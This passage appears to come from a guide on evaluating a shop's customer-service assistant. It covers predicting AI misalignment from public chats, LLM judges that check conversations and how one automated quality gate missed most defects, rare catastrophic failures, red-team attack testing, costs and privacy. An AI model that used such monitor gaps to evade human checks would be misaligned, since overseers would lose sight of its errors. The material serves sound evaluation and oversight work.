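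Before launch, the shop has no conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tool-using agents as for other behaviours. Public chats could therefore help the shop test how the assistant handles harassment or talk of self-harm, but they are a poor guide to how it will handle refunds.

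### A judge that reads everything

A judge that reads every conversation has no sampling error, covers what customers really ask, and can have the correct policies in its prompt, so a manager might reasonably ask why the shop needs separate evaluations at all. Pinterest uses such a system to label more than a million items a day, and Dobi and colleagues report that its accuracy is within about 3% of human reviewers'.

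Before Pinterest uses a judge for a new policy, it compares the judge's results with the majority vote of three people. It continues to send a random sample to human reviewers, and it repeats the check against expert labels when models change. Without the human labels, Pinterest could not tell whether a rise in measured harm came from more harmful posts or a less accurate judge.

A judge without such checks can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore and compared its automatic quality gate with human review of the same conversations. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate reported no failures. The correction formula can't help in that case, because with a flagged rate of zero it gives zero or a negative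 number, whatever the true rate is.

Most of the fault lay in the scoring form and the gate rather than in the judge. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 concerned the contents of the cart or the confirmation of an order, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the form had no suitable category. The gate never used the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed or broke a fixed rule. A form with a suitable category and a gate that used the scores would probably have caught much more. Some defects were harder for the judge to detect because they depended on several messages, such as a "confirm my order" that referred to an offer three turns earlier.

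The evidence comes from one company and from generated conversations that were designed to include many complicated orders. Conversations with ordinary customers would probably have contained more of the simple errors that the gate could catch. The case shows why a low flag rate is not evidence of quality until someone has compared the flags with human labels, but it does not prove that judges are generally this poor.

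Even a perfect judge could assess only conversations that have taken place. A new version of the assistant has no traffic until the shop releases it, and by then its false answers are reaching customers. Severe failures may take years to appear. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. At 50,000 conversations a week, the shop would wait almost four years on average for the first one. Their own replay method would probably miss it too, so they recommend other tests aimed at such risks. An attacker could try to cause that failure on the first day, so the shop has testers write 300 attacks. If the assistant resists them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate against similar attacks, but the bound does not cover attacks that the testers did not think of.

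The manager is partly right, because people don't need to read thousands of conversations for frequent errors that a judge detects reliably. The shop can have them work on calibration, rare harms and new tests instead.

### Cost and privacy

Staff time is the main expense. The estimates below assume four minutes per label, $35 an hour for staff, and the same illustrative token prices as for the refund answer, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. For each conversation, the judge reads 5,000 tokens, including 3,000 tokens of policies (about the length of Pinterest's policy prompt), and writes 100.

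| Work | Volume | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on all traffic | 50,000 conversations a week | $550 a week |
| Human labels | 500 random and 250 targeted a week | $1,750 a week |
| Full question set after a change | 500 questions, ten runs each | About $70 per run |

The two weekly items come to $2,300, or 4.6 cents per conversation. Labelling all the traffic by hand would take 83 full-time staff. The cost of a full test run excludes the largest expense, writing the questions and keeping their answers correct. Pinterest reports that LLM labels cost about 95% less than human ones, but a shop that dropped its human labels would have no way to check the LLM judge.

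All of this requires the shop to keep the text of its conversations. But customers write about illnesses, debts and family disputes when they explain a return, and most do not expect strangers to read it. The shop should tell them that it reviews conversations. It can then limit the exposure in several ways:

- Software removes names, addresses and order numbers before anyone reads a conversation. It replaces dates with intervals, because a reader who knows only that the headphones arrived "40 days ago" can still judge the answer.
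- Labellers see only the sampled conversations, and the system records who opened each one.
- The shop deletes the full text after a fixed period, subject to any legal duty to keep it, and retains the labels and totals.
- Staff rewrite a conversation before it becomes a test question, so that the question does not reproduce a customer's words.

Removing identifiers is imperfect, because a customer who mentions being the only vet in a small town has identified herself without giving a name. If the judge runs on another company's model, that company receives every conversation, so the shop might prefer to send it a random 5,000 instead. The standard error of the flag rate would rise from 0.12 points to about 0.4, which is still precise enough to detect a large change. Individual failures among the other 45,000 conversations would be harder to find, because the judge would not read them.

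Consent rules can also keep conversations out of the sample. For its replay study, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of the traffic. If the shop lets customers opt out of review, those with the most sensitive problems may be the most likely to do so, and the labelled sample would contain too few of the conversations in which a wrong answer does the most harm. The shop can still compare customers who opt out with those who don't on measures that don't require reading the text, such as how often they come back within a week or ask for a human.
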